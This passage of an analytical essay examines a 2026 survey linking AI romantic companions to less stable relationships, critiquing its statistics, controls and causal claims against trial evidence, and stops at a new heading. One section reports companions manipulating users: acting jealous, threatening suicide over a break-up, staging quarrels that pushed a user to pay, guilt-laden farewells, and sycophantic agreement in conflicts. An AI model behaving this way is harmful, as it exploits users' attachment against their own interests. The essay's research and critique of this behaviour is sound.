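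Many people seem to try a companion out of curiosity. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found experimentation or curiosity in 8.6% of the Reddit posts they analysed and emotional support in 8.4%, while only 2.3% came from people who had set out to find a relationship. In *'My Dataset of Love'*, most participants with AI partners said they had started out of curiosity. Eight of them had seen a sensational post about Lisa, a RedNote user whose romance with a ChatGPT character called DAN drew more than ten million views. The same study found that people were often in emotional distress as well when they started. Curiosity is a good explanation for the third of Wheatley respondents who had tried a companion without chatting often, but a weaker one for those who kept going.

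For regular users, sex is probably a larger part of the appeal than the questions about feelings suggest. In the Wheatley sample, 15% often chatted with a companion, and three-fifths of them (9% of the sample) also often role-played romantically or sexually. Sexual or intimate connection came up in only 3.2% of the Reddit posts, but people may be more candid in an anonymous survey than in a forum where other members know their username. A desire for sexual novelty can come from frustration with a partner, but contented couples can have it too, as they can an interest in pornography.

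The most common answer in the survey was that companions enhance relationships. This fits the idea that people use companions for practice better than the idea that they use them to meet unmet needs. In the Elon poll, 53% of people who used AI for social and emotional purposes turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. Someone who asks an AI companion how to apologise to their partner may reasonably believe that the companion helps, whether or not the advice is good.

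People's reasons for using a companion may also affect how it turns out for them. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from interviews with 30 people in a Chinese-language community that an AI companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. If so, a happily married man playing with a new technology and an unhappily married man looking for comfort could have opposite experiences, and an average across all users would describe neither of them.

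In their article for the Institute for Family Studies, Willoughby, Carroll and Toscano are more cautious about users' motives than they are in the report. They ask whether users want things their partner will not do or are frustrated with the relationship, among other possibilities, and answer "probably all of these" and more. To find out how common each reason is, they would have to ask users for their main reason and include curiosity, sex and practice among the choices.

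## What the relationship figures show

Most users believed that companions improved their relationships. To check this, Willoughby and colleagues asked all respondents about their relationships and compared the heaviest users with the rest. Heavy users were less likely to report a highly stable relationship or high-quality communication, but more likely to report high satisfaction. The reported 46% lower "likelihood" of a stable relationship is a difference in odds. The probability was lower by 14 percentage points, or about a third.

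### How the researchers compared users with other respondents

The researchers defined heavy users as people who often chatted with a companion and also often role-played romantically or sexually with one. They were 9% of the sample, or about 220 people. The comparison group consisted of people who used companions occasionally, infrequently or never. A chart in the report labels the groups "AI Use" and "No AI Use", but the second label is wrong, because about a third of the whole sample had experimented with chatting. People who often did only one of the two activities, about 10% of the sample, are presumably in the comparison group too, but this is unclear.

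The relationship results therefore do not describe the 15% in the headline. Two in five people who often chatted with a companion did not often role-play, so they are not among the heavy users. If trouble rises with use, the lighter users in the comparison group make the differences smaller than they would be between heavy users and people who have never tried a companion. The researchers could have checked this by reporting results for each of the four answers from "never" to "often".

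They then divided scores for satisfaction, stability and communication into "high" and "average or low". For each measure, a statistical model estimated how much the chance of a high score differed between heavy users and other respondents. The models controlled for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, which roughly means that they compared heavy users with other respondents who were similar in those ways.

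### What the three scales measure

Willoughby and colleagues took the three questions in their stability scale from a set of relationship questionnaires called RELATE. *Differentiation of self and relationship attachment, quality, and stability*, a study of Spanish and American couples, gives the wording of the three-item RELATE scale it used. Respondents rate how often they have thought their relationship might be in trouble, how often they and their partner have discussed ending it, and how often they have broken up and got back together. The answers run from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and researchers reverse the scores so that a higher number means more stability.

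All three questions are about the past, and none sets a time limit. A woman who left her boyfriend twice in their first year but has been happy with him for the four years since would score lower than someone who started dating last month and has had no time for a crisis. Her difficulties could also have ended before she first used a chatbot.

For satisfaction, respondents rated five aspects of their relationship, including physical intimacy and the quality of communication, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

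The communication scale is harder to interpret. Willoughby and colleagues describe it as a validated four-item measure of communication with one's partner, but they do not print the items, and the source they cite is an "Online self-disclosure scale". Mýlek, Dědková and Schouten, who developed that scale, examined how social anxiety and depressed moods affect the way teenagers communicate with acquaintances online in *Adolescents' Online Communication and Self-Disclosure to Online and Offline Acquaintances* (2024). The Wheatley researchers may have reworded the items to refer to a partner, or the citation may be a mistake. If the scale does measure self-disclosure, a low score means that people tell their partner little about themselves, not that they argue badly or fail to listen. The result would then partly repeat the finding that many users keep things from their partner.

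### Odds and probabilities

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual model for outcomes with two categories, produces them. Willoughby and colleagues do not name their method, but their figures match odds ratios.

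After the controls, the model's estimated probability of a highly stable relationship was 42.4% for the comparison group and 28.2% for heavy users. The odds were 0.424 ÷ 0.576 = 0.74 for the comparison group and 0.282 ÷ 0.718 = 0.39 for heavy users. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.53, which means heavy users' odds were about 47% lower. The report's figure is 46%, and rounding explains the difference. The table gives the same calculation for all three outcomes.

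| Outcome | Comparison group | Heavy users | Difference in points | Relative change in probability | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14.2 | −33% | −47% |
| High-quality communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −8.5 | −10% | −40% |
| High satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +7.6 | +15% | +36% |

Willoughby and colleagues correctly write that the "odds" of high satisfaction rose by 36%. But they write that regular use "lowered this likelihood by 46%" for stability, and they describe a 40% decrease in the likelihood of high-quality communication. Most readers will take "likelihood" to mean probability. If heavy users were 46% less likely to have a highly stable relationship, about 23% of them would have one, rather than 28%. The error is much larger for communication. A 40% lower probability would leave 49% of heavy users with high-quality communication, but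 the report's chart shows 74%.

Further down the same page, the report gives the same three results as a 7% increase and decreases of 14% and 9%. These are differences in percentage points, although the report presents them as percentages. In their article for the Institute for Family Studies, Willoughby, Carroll and Toscano give only the 46% and 40% figures and mention the higher satisfaction without a number.

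*Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns that journalists and other readers naturally mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities, even when researchers have worded it carefully. In the paper's example, people who received a subsidy for malaria tests were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, but the odds ratio was 2.7. The two measures are close only when the outcome is rare. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* puts the limit at about 10%, and the lowest probability in the Wheatley results is 28%.

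A relative change in probability can also mislead, because its size depends on which outcome one describes. Heavy users were about 10% less likely than others to have high-quality communication, but almost 50% more likely to have average or low communication (26.1% versus 17.6%). Both descriptions are accurate, so someone could play down the result by quoting only the first. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is the same for either outcome, which makes it the safest figure to quote.

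The report has no margins of error for these differences. A rough calculation that ignores the controls gives a 95% range of about 8 to 21 points for stability, 2 to 15 for communication and 1 to 14 for satisfaction. The stability result is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, while the satisfaction result only just passes the usual test. In numbers of people, about 62 of the 220 heavy users had a highly stable relationship, and about 93 would have had one if they had matched everyone else. (As with the 15%, these ranges assume a random sample and honest answers.)

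### More satisfied but less stable

Satisfaction and stability usually go together, but they are not the same thing. In the study of Spanish and American couples, the correlation between women's scores for relationship quality and stability was 0.54 in one country and 0.63 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Differentiation of self and relationship attachment, quality, and stability* notes that someone can be fairly satisfied and still be open to finding a "better" partner. A couple can also fight, separate and reunite, and enjoy the reunions.

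Willoughby and colleagues analysed the five satisfaction items separately and found that physical intimacy was the only one with which heavy users were more likely to be satisfied. The "higher satisfaction" is therefore largely about sex and affection, and does not mean that heavy users were happier with their relationship in general.

Heavy users also reported more sexual activity of every kind the researchers measured:

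| Average score | Heavy users | Comparison group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masturbation | 3.36 | 2.46 | < .001 |
| Pornography use | 2.94 | 2.17 | < .001 |
| Sexual intercourse with their partner | 1.97 | 1.76 | .009 |

The Wheatley Institute report does not explain the scales behind these averages, so readers cannot convert the difference of 0.21 in intercourse into times a week or a month. This difference is clearly the smallest of the three, but heavy users still had somewhat more sex with their partners than other people did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots had replaced their partners sexually.

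The Wheatley Institute report explains the mixed results with what it calls "fragile satisfaction". On this account, a user who is upset with a partner turns to the AI, feels better and never has the difficult conversation. The relationship seems fine because the problem never comes up. Over time the user comes to prefer the AI's way of responding, starts to want a partner who "gets them" in the same way, and becomes less committed to the current one. The AI may also provide quick sexual satisfaction, so the couple would not have to work on their sex life.

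The explanation is plausible, and it resembles the triangulation that therapists warn about. But the authors proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it. In the report, they qualify it with "perhaps" and "it is possible", but in the article for the Institute for Family Studies, they write that the pattern is "likely due to the false and temporary sense of happiness" that companions may bring, although they had no further evidence.

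Some of the report's results also fit poorly with the idea that the AI made people feel better about their conflicts. If it had, heavy users should also have been more satisfied with their communication, and they were not. A simpler explanation is that some people are more interested in sex than others. These people would use more pornography, try more sexual role-play with a chatbot and have more sex with their partner, and they might be more satisfied with physical intimacy as a result. This would explain the satisfaction result without any effect of the AI, but not why their relationships were less stable.

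To test the "fragile satisfaction" explanation, researchers could ask users whether they avoid raising problems with their partner after talking to the AI. They could also survey the same people a year later. If the explanation is right, satisfaction should have fallen more among heavy users than among others. Without such a prediction, the explanation is too flexible, because the Wheatley report treats higher satisfaction among users as a sign of hidden harm and would presumably have treated lower satisfaction as a sign of harm too.

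Careless answers could also have produced part of the pattern. Someone who ticks the highest answer to every question will appear to be a heavy user, very satisfied, and sexually active in every way. They will also appear to have a very unstable relationship, because the highest answer on that scale means thinking "very often" that the relationship is in trouble. Suppose 15% of the heavy users, about 33 people, answered like this and the rest answered like the comparison group. Then 56.9% of heavy users would report high satisfaction (15% + 85% × 49.3%), exactly the published figure. High stability would be 36%, which would account for nearly half of the gap between the comparison group's 42.4% and the heavy users' 28.2%.

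Respondents who gave bogus answers would have raised the scores on all five satisfaction items, not only the one about physical intimacy. They would probably have raised the communication scores too, unless those items were negatively worded. The researchers also removed straight-liners, who give the same answer to question after question. Bogus answers are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though they may have widened the stability gap.

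### What the models did not control for

The analysis adjusts for five characteristics but leaves out several others that could affect both companion use and the answers about relationship stability.

The models omit how long the couple had been together. Someone six years into a relationship has had more time to think about ending it than someone six months in. The models also omit whether people were dating, engaged or married. Married respondents used companions more than dating ones did. If married couples are generally more stable, leaving out marital status would have hidden part of the association between companion use and instability. The models don't account for children either. A new baby strains many couples and gives parents long evenings at home with a phone, so it could affect both stability and companion use.

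*Pornography use tends to have a negative association with relationship stability* (Dolan, 2023) describes an earlier study in which Willoughby and Carson Dover surveyed 3,750 US adults in committed relationships, also through Qualtrics. They controlled for gender, education, relationship length, number of children and frequency of sex with the partner. The AI study did not control for the last three.

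The pornography study's stability measure covered the same three things: thinking the relationship was in trouble, discussing ending it, and separating and reuniting. People who used more pornography reported less stability. BYU News' *Pornography use at any level harms romantic relationships, says new BYU study* described the negative impact on stability as "pronounced". Heavy users of AI companions also use considerably more pornography than other people. Pornography, or whatever leads people to use a lot of it, could therefore account for some of the 14-point gap in stability, and that part of the gap would exist even without AI companions.

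Willoughby and Dover have a possible reply. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Does Pornography Use Affect Relationship Well-Being?*, they mention pleas from experts not to "overcontrol" pornography research by considering a dozen factors at once, and argue that a basic negative association has persisted regardless of context. Too many controls can remove a real effect. If an AI companion harms a relationship partly because it generates pornography, a model that holds pornography use constant will leave out that part of the harm. It would therefore have been best to publish the results both with and without pornography in the model. The researchers had the data, since they report the averages.

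Mental health is also missing. A depressed person may see trouble in a relationship that looks fine to their partner, and may also be more likely to seek comfort from a chatbot. In the Wheatley Institute's 2025 survey, over half of the men who used AI for romantic or sexual purposes were at risk of depression, almost double the rate among other men. Among women who did so, the share was over 60%. After the researchers controlled for age, gender, religious attendance and social media use, the difference in depression scores was small, according to Dolan's article on the journal version. Depression could therefore explain some of the gap in stability, but probably not most of it. It also would not explain why heavy users were more satisfied with physical intimacy.

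### What is lost by cutting the scales in two

Scores on the three-question stability scale range from the lowest answer on every question to the highest. The researchers reduced this range to two categories, so someone who has occasionally wondered whether the relationship is in trouble may be grouped with someone who breaks up every few months. They do not state what score counted as "high".

Only about four in ten people in the comparison group had "high" stability, so the cutoff was probably near the top of the scale. Many of those who missed it may have had nothing worse than a few doubts. More than eight in ten had "high" communication, so that cutoff must have been much lower relative to how people answered. "High" therefore means something different in each row of the table, and a reader cannot tell whether heavy users' relationships were mostly in crisis or just slightly less secure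 than average. Average scores for each group would have made this clear, and the report does give averages for sexual behaviour.

*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, explains that dividing a scale into categories discards information, and that the loss is greatest with only two categories. The results can also change with the dividing line. Researchers can introduce bias if they try several lines and keep the one with the strongest result, but not if they split at the median or another point they chose in advance. There is no sign that Willoughby and colleagues picked their lines by looking for the strongest result, but they do not report how they chose them or whether other choices gave similar answers.

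*Checking assumptions*, a paper on sex and gender in health research, gives an example in which splitting one of two moderately correlated measures at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. Losing power makes real differences harder to detect, so splitting the scale does not by itself explain the large stability gap. But the survey's 2,431 responses could have supported a more precise answer than the published one, especially since the researchers also reduced the four-point scale of companion use to two groups.

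### No break-ups were observed

Willoughby and colleagues write in the executive summary, and repeat on the institute's web page, that companion use is linked to "an increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce". But every respondent was in a relationship when they took the survey, and the researchers did not contact them again. The data include only break-ups after which the couple got back together.

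*Predicting Divorce and Permanent Separation*, by Booth, Johnson and colleagues, followed people over time and found that those with high scores on an instability scale were nine times more likely to divorce than those with low scores. The less stable couples in the Wheatley sample will therefore probably separate more often. How much more often is unknown, because that study used a different scale and young dating couples can part much more easily than married ones.

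The survey could also understate the link between companion use and break-ups, because couples who had already separated over a companion are missing from the data. To measure the risk of a break-up, researchers would need to recruit couples, record their companion use and check a year or two later which couples were still together.

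## Whether AI companions cause the trouble

Willoughby and colleagues make a causal claim in one heading of their executive summary, "Secret soulmates decrease the stability of real-life relationships." But in the text below it, they acknowledge that "the direction of these relationships is unclear" because they surveyed people only once. In a heading in the conclusion, they write more cautiously that companions "may impact" stability. They also write there that companions seem particularly attractive to people in low-quality relationships, which would mean that the trouble came before the companion.

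*The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction* (Hakala, 2026), a master's thesis by a co-author of the Wheatley report, analysed the same 2,431 people with structural equation modelling, which fits several regressions together. Its subtitle also uses causal language, describing companion use as "eroding" stability, but its abstract reports only a negative association. Hakala found no significant direct link between companion use and satisfaction, except among people who perceived their companion as highly realistic. The higher satisfaction in the Wheatley report may therefore depend on how the report grouped users and scores, but the link with stability appears in both analyses.

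Willoughby and colleagues argue that the link deserves attention because it suggests unhealthy dynamics, whether the companion use or the unhappiness came first. That is a fair reason for therapists to treat companion use as a warning sign, but the advice to couples depends on which came first. Giving up the companions should help if they cause the unhappiness. If the couple was already unhappy, giving them up removes a comfort and leaves the unhappiness in place.

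### Four explanations and what each predicts

AI companions could harm relationships by raising expectations, taking up time, or leading people to take complaints to the companion instead of their partner. If so, users' relationships should be ordinary before they start using a companion and get worse afterwards, with larger declines among heavier users.

An unhappy relationship could instead lead people to use an AI companion. A woman who expects her boyfriend to leave has an obvious reason to look for reassurance elsewhere. In that case, doubts about the relationship should start before the use of a companion.

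A third factor, such as loneliness, depression or a strong interest in sex, could also cause both AI companion use and relationship instability. If so, the link between them should shrink when researchers compare people with similar levels of that factor.

Finally, careless respondents may have created the link. If so, it should disappear when researchers use trap questions to screen out those respondents, or use records from people's phones instead of their answers.

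| Explanation | What should happen over time | What should happen if users stop |
|---|---|---|
| Companions harm relationships | Trouble follows use | Relationships improve |
| Unhappy relationships lead to use | Use follows trouble | Little change, or users feel worse |
| Loneliness, depression or sexual interest leads to both | Use and trouble both follow the third factor | Little change |
| False answers create the link | No consistent order | No change |

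The Wheatley figures fit all four explanations. After the controls, 28.2% of heavy users had a highly stable relationship, compared with 42.4% of other respondents, and heavy users were 9% of the sample. From these numbers one can also work out how common heavy use was among people with highly stable relationships:

(0.09 × 0.282) ÷ (0.09 × 0.282 + 0.91 × 0.424) ≈ 6%.

The same calculation gives about 11% for everyone else. So if people in less stable relationships were 1.8 times as likely as others to become heavy users, that would produce the whole gap even if companions had no effect on couples. That is not a large difference, and unhappy partners are very likely to be at least somewhat more interested in an AI girlfriend or boyfriend.

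More than one explanation can be true of the same person. One of the young women whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed turned to her AI companion when her boyfriend was thinking of leaving her. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a further paper on the same 16 people, describes what followed. The companion acted jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend". When she visited his city, it sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else and adding "I could be better". Her relationship was in trouble before she turned to the companion, which then competed with her boyfriend. A one-time survey would record only that she used a companion and had an unstable relationship.

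### Experiments on love and conflict

Researchers can test whether chatbots cause the trouble by randomly assigning people to use one or not. This spreads lonely, unhappy and careless people roughly evenly across the groups, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

The trial closest to the Wheatley question is *Love, Actually?* (2026), in which Jiaming Jiang, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how using an AI companion affects real-life romantic relationships. According to Chen and Hiniker's one-sentence summary, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people, "for some populations". This is the best support so far for the idea that companions reduce the time people spend together. But the summary gives no effect size, and does not identify the populations or say whether they were single or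 in couples. An effect on single people's dating would differ from an effect on marriages. Less time with other people also does not necessarily mean more break-ups.

Chen and Hiniker also cite experimental research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that flatters and agrees, made people surer that they were right in a conflict with someone else and less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. This is very close to the triangulation that worries the Wheatley authors. One of the young adults interviewed said that a user who complains about her boyfriend will hear "that you're right and your boyfriend's wrong".

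In that case, though, the harm comes from the chatbot agreeing with the user rather than from romance. Someone who asks ordinary ChatGPT who was right in an argument about the washing-up could get the same flattering answer. Many people in the Wheatley comparison group presumably do this too, so comparing them with users of romantic companions could not have revealed the damage. People's willingness to apologise after one conversation is also weak evidence of whether they will separate a year later.

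### Trials of loneliness and social life

Most of the other trials measured loneliness or contact with people in general. None recruited couples or was designed to test a romantic chatbot. They offer only indirect evidence on whether AI companions cause trouble in relationships, by testing whether chatbots comfort people and whether they replace human company.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In the 2026 journal version, one of five studies found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness as much as talking to a person. According to the design newsletter UX Tigers, loneliness fell by 7 points on a 100-point scale in both cases, while watching YouTube videos made no significant difference. When the researchers falsely told participants that the AI was human, loneliness fell by 10 points. The participants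 were adults of all ages recruited online, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes De Freitas's own chatbot as friendly and caring. Another of the five studies found that the relief recurred over a week of daily use.

A later experiment found no lasting benefit from chatting with an AI. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial that Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral candidate at the University of British Columbia, ran with nearly 300 first-semester students. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another chatted with an AI built to be an ideal supportive friend, and a control group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. The two sets of results are compatible if talking to a chatbot soothes people for the moment but does not give them a friend, as texting a fellow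 student could.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano tested directly for harm to relationships by having 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. But people who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. Similarly, Hakala found that the link with stability depended on how realistic people thought their companion was. Neither study randomly assigned people to see a chatbot as human.

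In 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a larger trial. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, it followed 981 participants for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but everyone used ChatGPT, so no group went without a chatbot. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. Participants decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The result is therefore not a randomised finding, although it is often quoted as one.

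The better evidence on the effect of using AI at all comes from asking people to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The effects on loneliness are small if the coefficients are in standard deviations, as is usual with this notation.

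Most of these participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, not for romantic companionship. In written answers, they described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to ChatGPT. AI use could similarly reduce contact within a couple, for example if a man asks a chatbot to read over job applications he used to show his wife. If so, some of the harm the Wheatley researchers fear from romantic companions would also come from AI assistants in general, and the survey's comparison group would be affected too.

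Based on the trials, a few weeks of light use seems unlikely to have a large effect on the average couple. The trials provide much less evidence about the effects of spending every evening for a year with an AI partner. Ethics committees would be unlikely to let researchers assign people to do that, so the evidence on heavy romantic use comes mostly from people who chose it.

### Mental health and dependence

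Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to find stronger evidence of cause without running an experiment. They compared people's Reddit posts before and after they began using companions such as Replika with posts by similar people over the same period. If both groups started out alike and only the users changed, the companion becomes a more likely cause. Users' posts came to express more emotion and show more attention to other people, but they also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The study included nearly 2,000 Replika users, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

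This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as a gloomy temperament, but not of something that happens just when the person starts using the app. A man whose wife has left him may download Replika in the same week and write sadder posts for months. Researchers who see only his posts could easily attribute the sadness to Replika.

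Another study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, is even harder to interpret. The participants who confided most in chatbots had the lowest well-being, particularly if they had few people to talk to. People with more to be unhappy about have more to confide, so this correlation doesn't show that confiding lowers well-being. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) nevertheless presents it as evidence that confiding in an AI works "in the wrong direction".

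The Wheatley report also mentions research on compulsive use and addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more cautious review of 12 studies. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Involvement ranges from casual interest to something much deeper.

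Some people nonetheless describe their use as an addiction. Chen and Hiniker quote a young woman who called hers "an addiction that keeps me coming back", and another who skipped classes and stopped studying for exams to chat. Four of the 16 participants wondered whether they might one day share a reality with their companion, or firmly believed they would, and one man imagined waking in his companion's arms after his death. These accounts are worrying whatever the right diagnosis is. But they come from people who had a romance with an AI and agreed to talk about it, so they cannot show how often use goes this far. The Wheatley survey's "often" category could include people nothing like them.

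Rebecca Ortiz, who surveyed 18- to 21-year-olds at Syracuse University, says that for some users, AI companions may be "related, not necessarily causing, but related" to less healthy romantic beliefs and behaviour.

### Whether companions are built to hold on to users

A chatbot is more likely to take time away from a partner if it is hard to stop using. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker looked for signs of this in their participants' interviews and chats. Some companions ended nearly every reply with a question, so the conversation had no natural stopping point. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, its reply expressed worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When a woman said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, adding, "But until then, you always have me."

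In much nastier cases, one companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up, and another staged quarrels and "blocked" its user. She used up her daily allowance of free messages trying to win it back and had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that make people act in the product's interest instead of their own by exploiting their impulse to build and look after relationships. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) similarly argue on theoretical grounds that companion products use emotionally manipulative design to turn intimacy into a commodity.

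Chen and Hiniker write that companies "designed" companions to hold on tightly, but their evidence is chatbot messages, which don't show what the developers intended. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a possessive man in a book. A language model given that description may produce the threat even if no one at the company asked for it. The researchers also asked participants for screenshots of difficult and tense conversations, so the collection probably contains more drama than ordinary chats. One companion, on the general chatbot DeepSeek, discouraged attachment. For several days it rejected a young woman's declarations of love and told her to love someone in the real world, though its replies changed after she persisted.

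Goodbyes allow a cleaner test, because researchers can see exactly what an app does when someone tries to leave. Julian De Freitas, whose trials found that companions relieve loneliness, has also studied how they keep users from leaving. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's account of a seminar he gave, mentions emotional tactics that make leaving harder. In *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (2025), he and his colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. About four in ten met with such tactics, including appeals to guilt and hints of something the user would miss. The researchers then tested the tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

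A fourteenfold increase can amount to a few extra messages, because most people do almost nothing in a chat after saying goodbye. The experiment shows that the tactics keep people chatting at that moment, but not that they add hours a week or take time away from a partner. The apps in the experiment were companion apps, whereas the Wheatley respondents used ChatGPT most.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 2,026 UK adults, in which they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They adjusted the model's internal workings to turn this behaviour up or down in small steps. Over the four weeks, participants came to enjoy the relationship-seeking chatbot less, but they showed growing signs of attachment to it and more interest in future AI companionship. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. The chatbots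 were not specifically romantic, and the researchers did not select people with partners. Still, the trial is good evidence that a friendly manner alone can make people want more of a chatbot without making them better off.

### The case that companions help

Some of the benefits young adults described to Chen and Hiniker would also help the people they live with, including partners. One autistic man has meltdowns between therapy sessions. When this happens, he goes to his room, talks to his AI boyfriends for about 20 minutes and returns to his family calm. A woman with depression and anxiety says her companion's encouragement has made her much better at taking her medication.

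But comfort from a companion can also replace better help. Another participant stopped both his medication and his therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. He was pleased with the result, perhaps rightly, but a therapist would normally want to make that decision with him. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* quotes a user who was "hardly left with any time to talk to my friends".

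The other benefit users describe is practice for human relationships. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants learned from her chatbot to tell a boyfriend right away when he upset her, instead of saying nothing and later "exploding right in his face". A man said his companion had made him "a better boyfriend for the future". Neither had yet had much chance to try out what they had learned with a human partner.

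PsyPost's *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* describes a more demanding kind of practice, in which men went through stages of virtual dating and discussed their negative thoughts with a psychotherapist between stages. In the last stage, the AI showed no romantic interest, so that the men could experience rejection in a safe setting. The participants were single, so the exercise provides no evidence about couples. But it suggests that useful practice requires a character that can refuse and a person who helps the user learn from it, and a commercial companion that agrees with everything provides neither.

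AI companions could also be a sexual outlet for people whose partner is ill, away or less interested in sex, which might take pressure off the couple. The Wheatley finding that heavy users had slightly more sex with their partners doesn't contradict this idea, but no trial seems to have tested it. The benefit would also depend on whether the partner knew about it and minded.

### The comparison with pornography

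Much of the pornography research that Willoughby and colleagues rely on is correlational, like their own survey, and can't establish cause. For example, they write that regular pornography use can lead people to think of leaving a partner, but the study they cite, a 2016 paper on couples by Willoughby and Carroll, has the word "associations" in its title. Sexually unhappy people have a reason to watch more pornography, just as lonely people have a reason to talk to a chatbot. In some couples, the damage may also come from secrecy or moral objections to pornography rather than from any change in what the viewer expects.

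Experiments have not settled the dispute. In 1989 the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues reported that men who had looked at magazine centrefolds felt less love for their partners. The result was well-known support for the idea that idealised images make real partners less appealing. Rhonda Balzarini and her colleagues repeated the experiment three times and did not find the effect, as they reported in 2017. Looking at pictures for a few minutes in a laboratory is not equivalent to using pornography for years, but the failed replications do weaken the case for the mechanism that the Wheatley researchers want to extend to AI.

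The survey results also fit the comparison with pornography poorly. If companions worked the way the authors say pornography does, heavy users should have been less satisfied with physical intimacy. It was the only aspect of the relationship with which they were more likely to be satisfied.

Companions also differ from pornography in ways that could make them better or worse for couples. Unlike pornography, a companion can ask about the user's day, take sides in a quarrel or send a message when he is out with his wife. The emotional side of companion use might be closer to an intimate online friendship with someone the partner has never met. But a user can also ask a companion how to make up with his wife, and sometimes the advice will be good.

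### A study that could decide

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to follow couples over time and change what some of them do. There seems to be no published study of this kind on AI romantic companions.

Researchers could begin by recruiting couples in which one partner is a heavy user, and asking both partners about the relationship every month for a year. The partner's answers matter because the user may want to defend the companion. The stability questions would need to specify a period, such as "in the past month", because respondents to the Wheatley survey could have counted a separation from years ago. With the users' permission, software on their phones would record how long they spent with chatbots, so the results would not depend on how people interpret "often". A few attention-check questions would identify careless respondents.

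The researchers would then randomly assign half of the users to give up their companion, or cut back to a fixed number of minutes, for perhaps three months. The other half would stop for one day, as the control group did in the study by Zhao and colleagues, so that everyone who signs up is willing to stop and neither group consists only of people ready to quit.

The number of couples needed depends on the size of the effect. If stopping use of AI companions raised the share with a highly stable relationship from 28% to 42%, closing the whole gap in the Wheatley data, a study would need about 180 couples in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual test. If companions caused only half of the gap, it would need nearly 700 in each group. Heavy users were 9% of the Wheatley sample, so finding 1,400 of them would mean screening more than 15,000 partnered young adults,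 and more if some refused to take part. Comparing average scores instead of splitting couples into "high" and "not high" would reduce these numbers.

Secrecy is a harder problem than cost in studying couples. About 30% of regular users in the survey said their partner knew nothing about the companion. Inviting these couples to a study of AI romance may expose the secret and cause the trouble researchers want to measure, but leaving them out would exclude the people the report is named after. Researchers could recruit couples for a general study of phones and AI and keep each partner's answers from the other, but an ethics committee might object to enrolling someone who doesn't know what the study is really about.

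The trial would also have to last long enough for users to get over losing their companions. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some people grieve when an update merely changes a companion's personality. In the first weeks after giving one up, users could be miserable and short-tempered with their partners, so a two-week trial might make stopping look harmful even if it helped later.

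If couples in which the user stopped became more stable than the others, and both partners noticed the change, continued use would be at least part of the cause. If stopping made no difference, earlier unhappiness or some third factor would be a more likely explanation, although the companion might also have done damage that stopping could not undo. The monthly answers would help test that last possibility if the study also included couples in which nobody used a companion at the start. Some of these people would start using one during the year, and the researchers could check whether their doubts about the relationship began before or after they did.

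## How the finding was retold and used

No trial of this kind existed when the survey came out in May 2026. Journalists could draw on the authors' report, press release and article, and several retellings claim more than the survey found.

### How the whole "1 in 7" became secret

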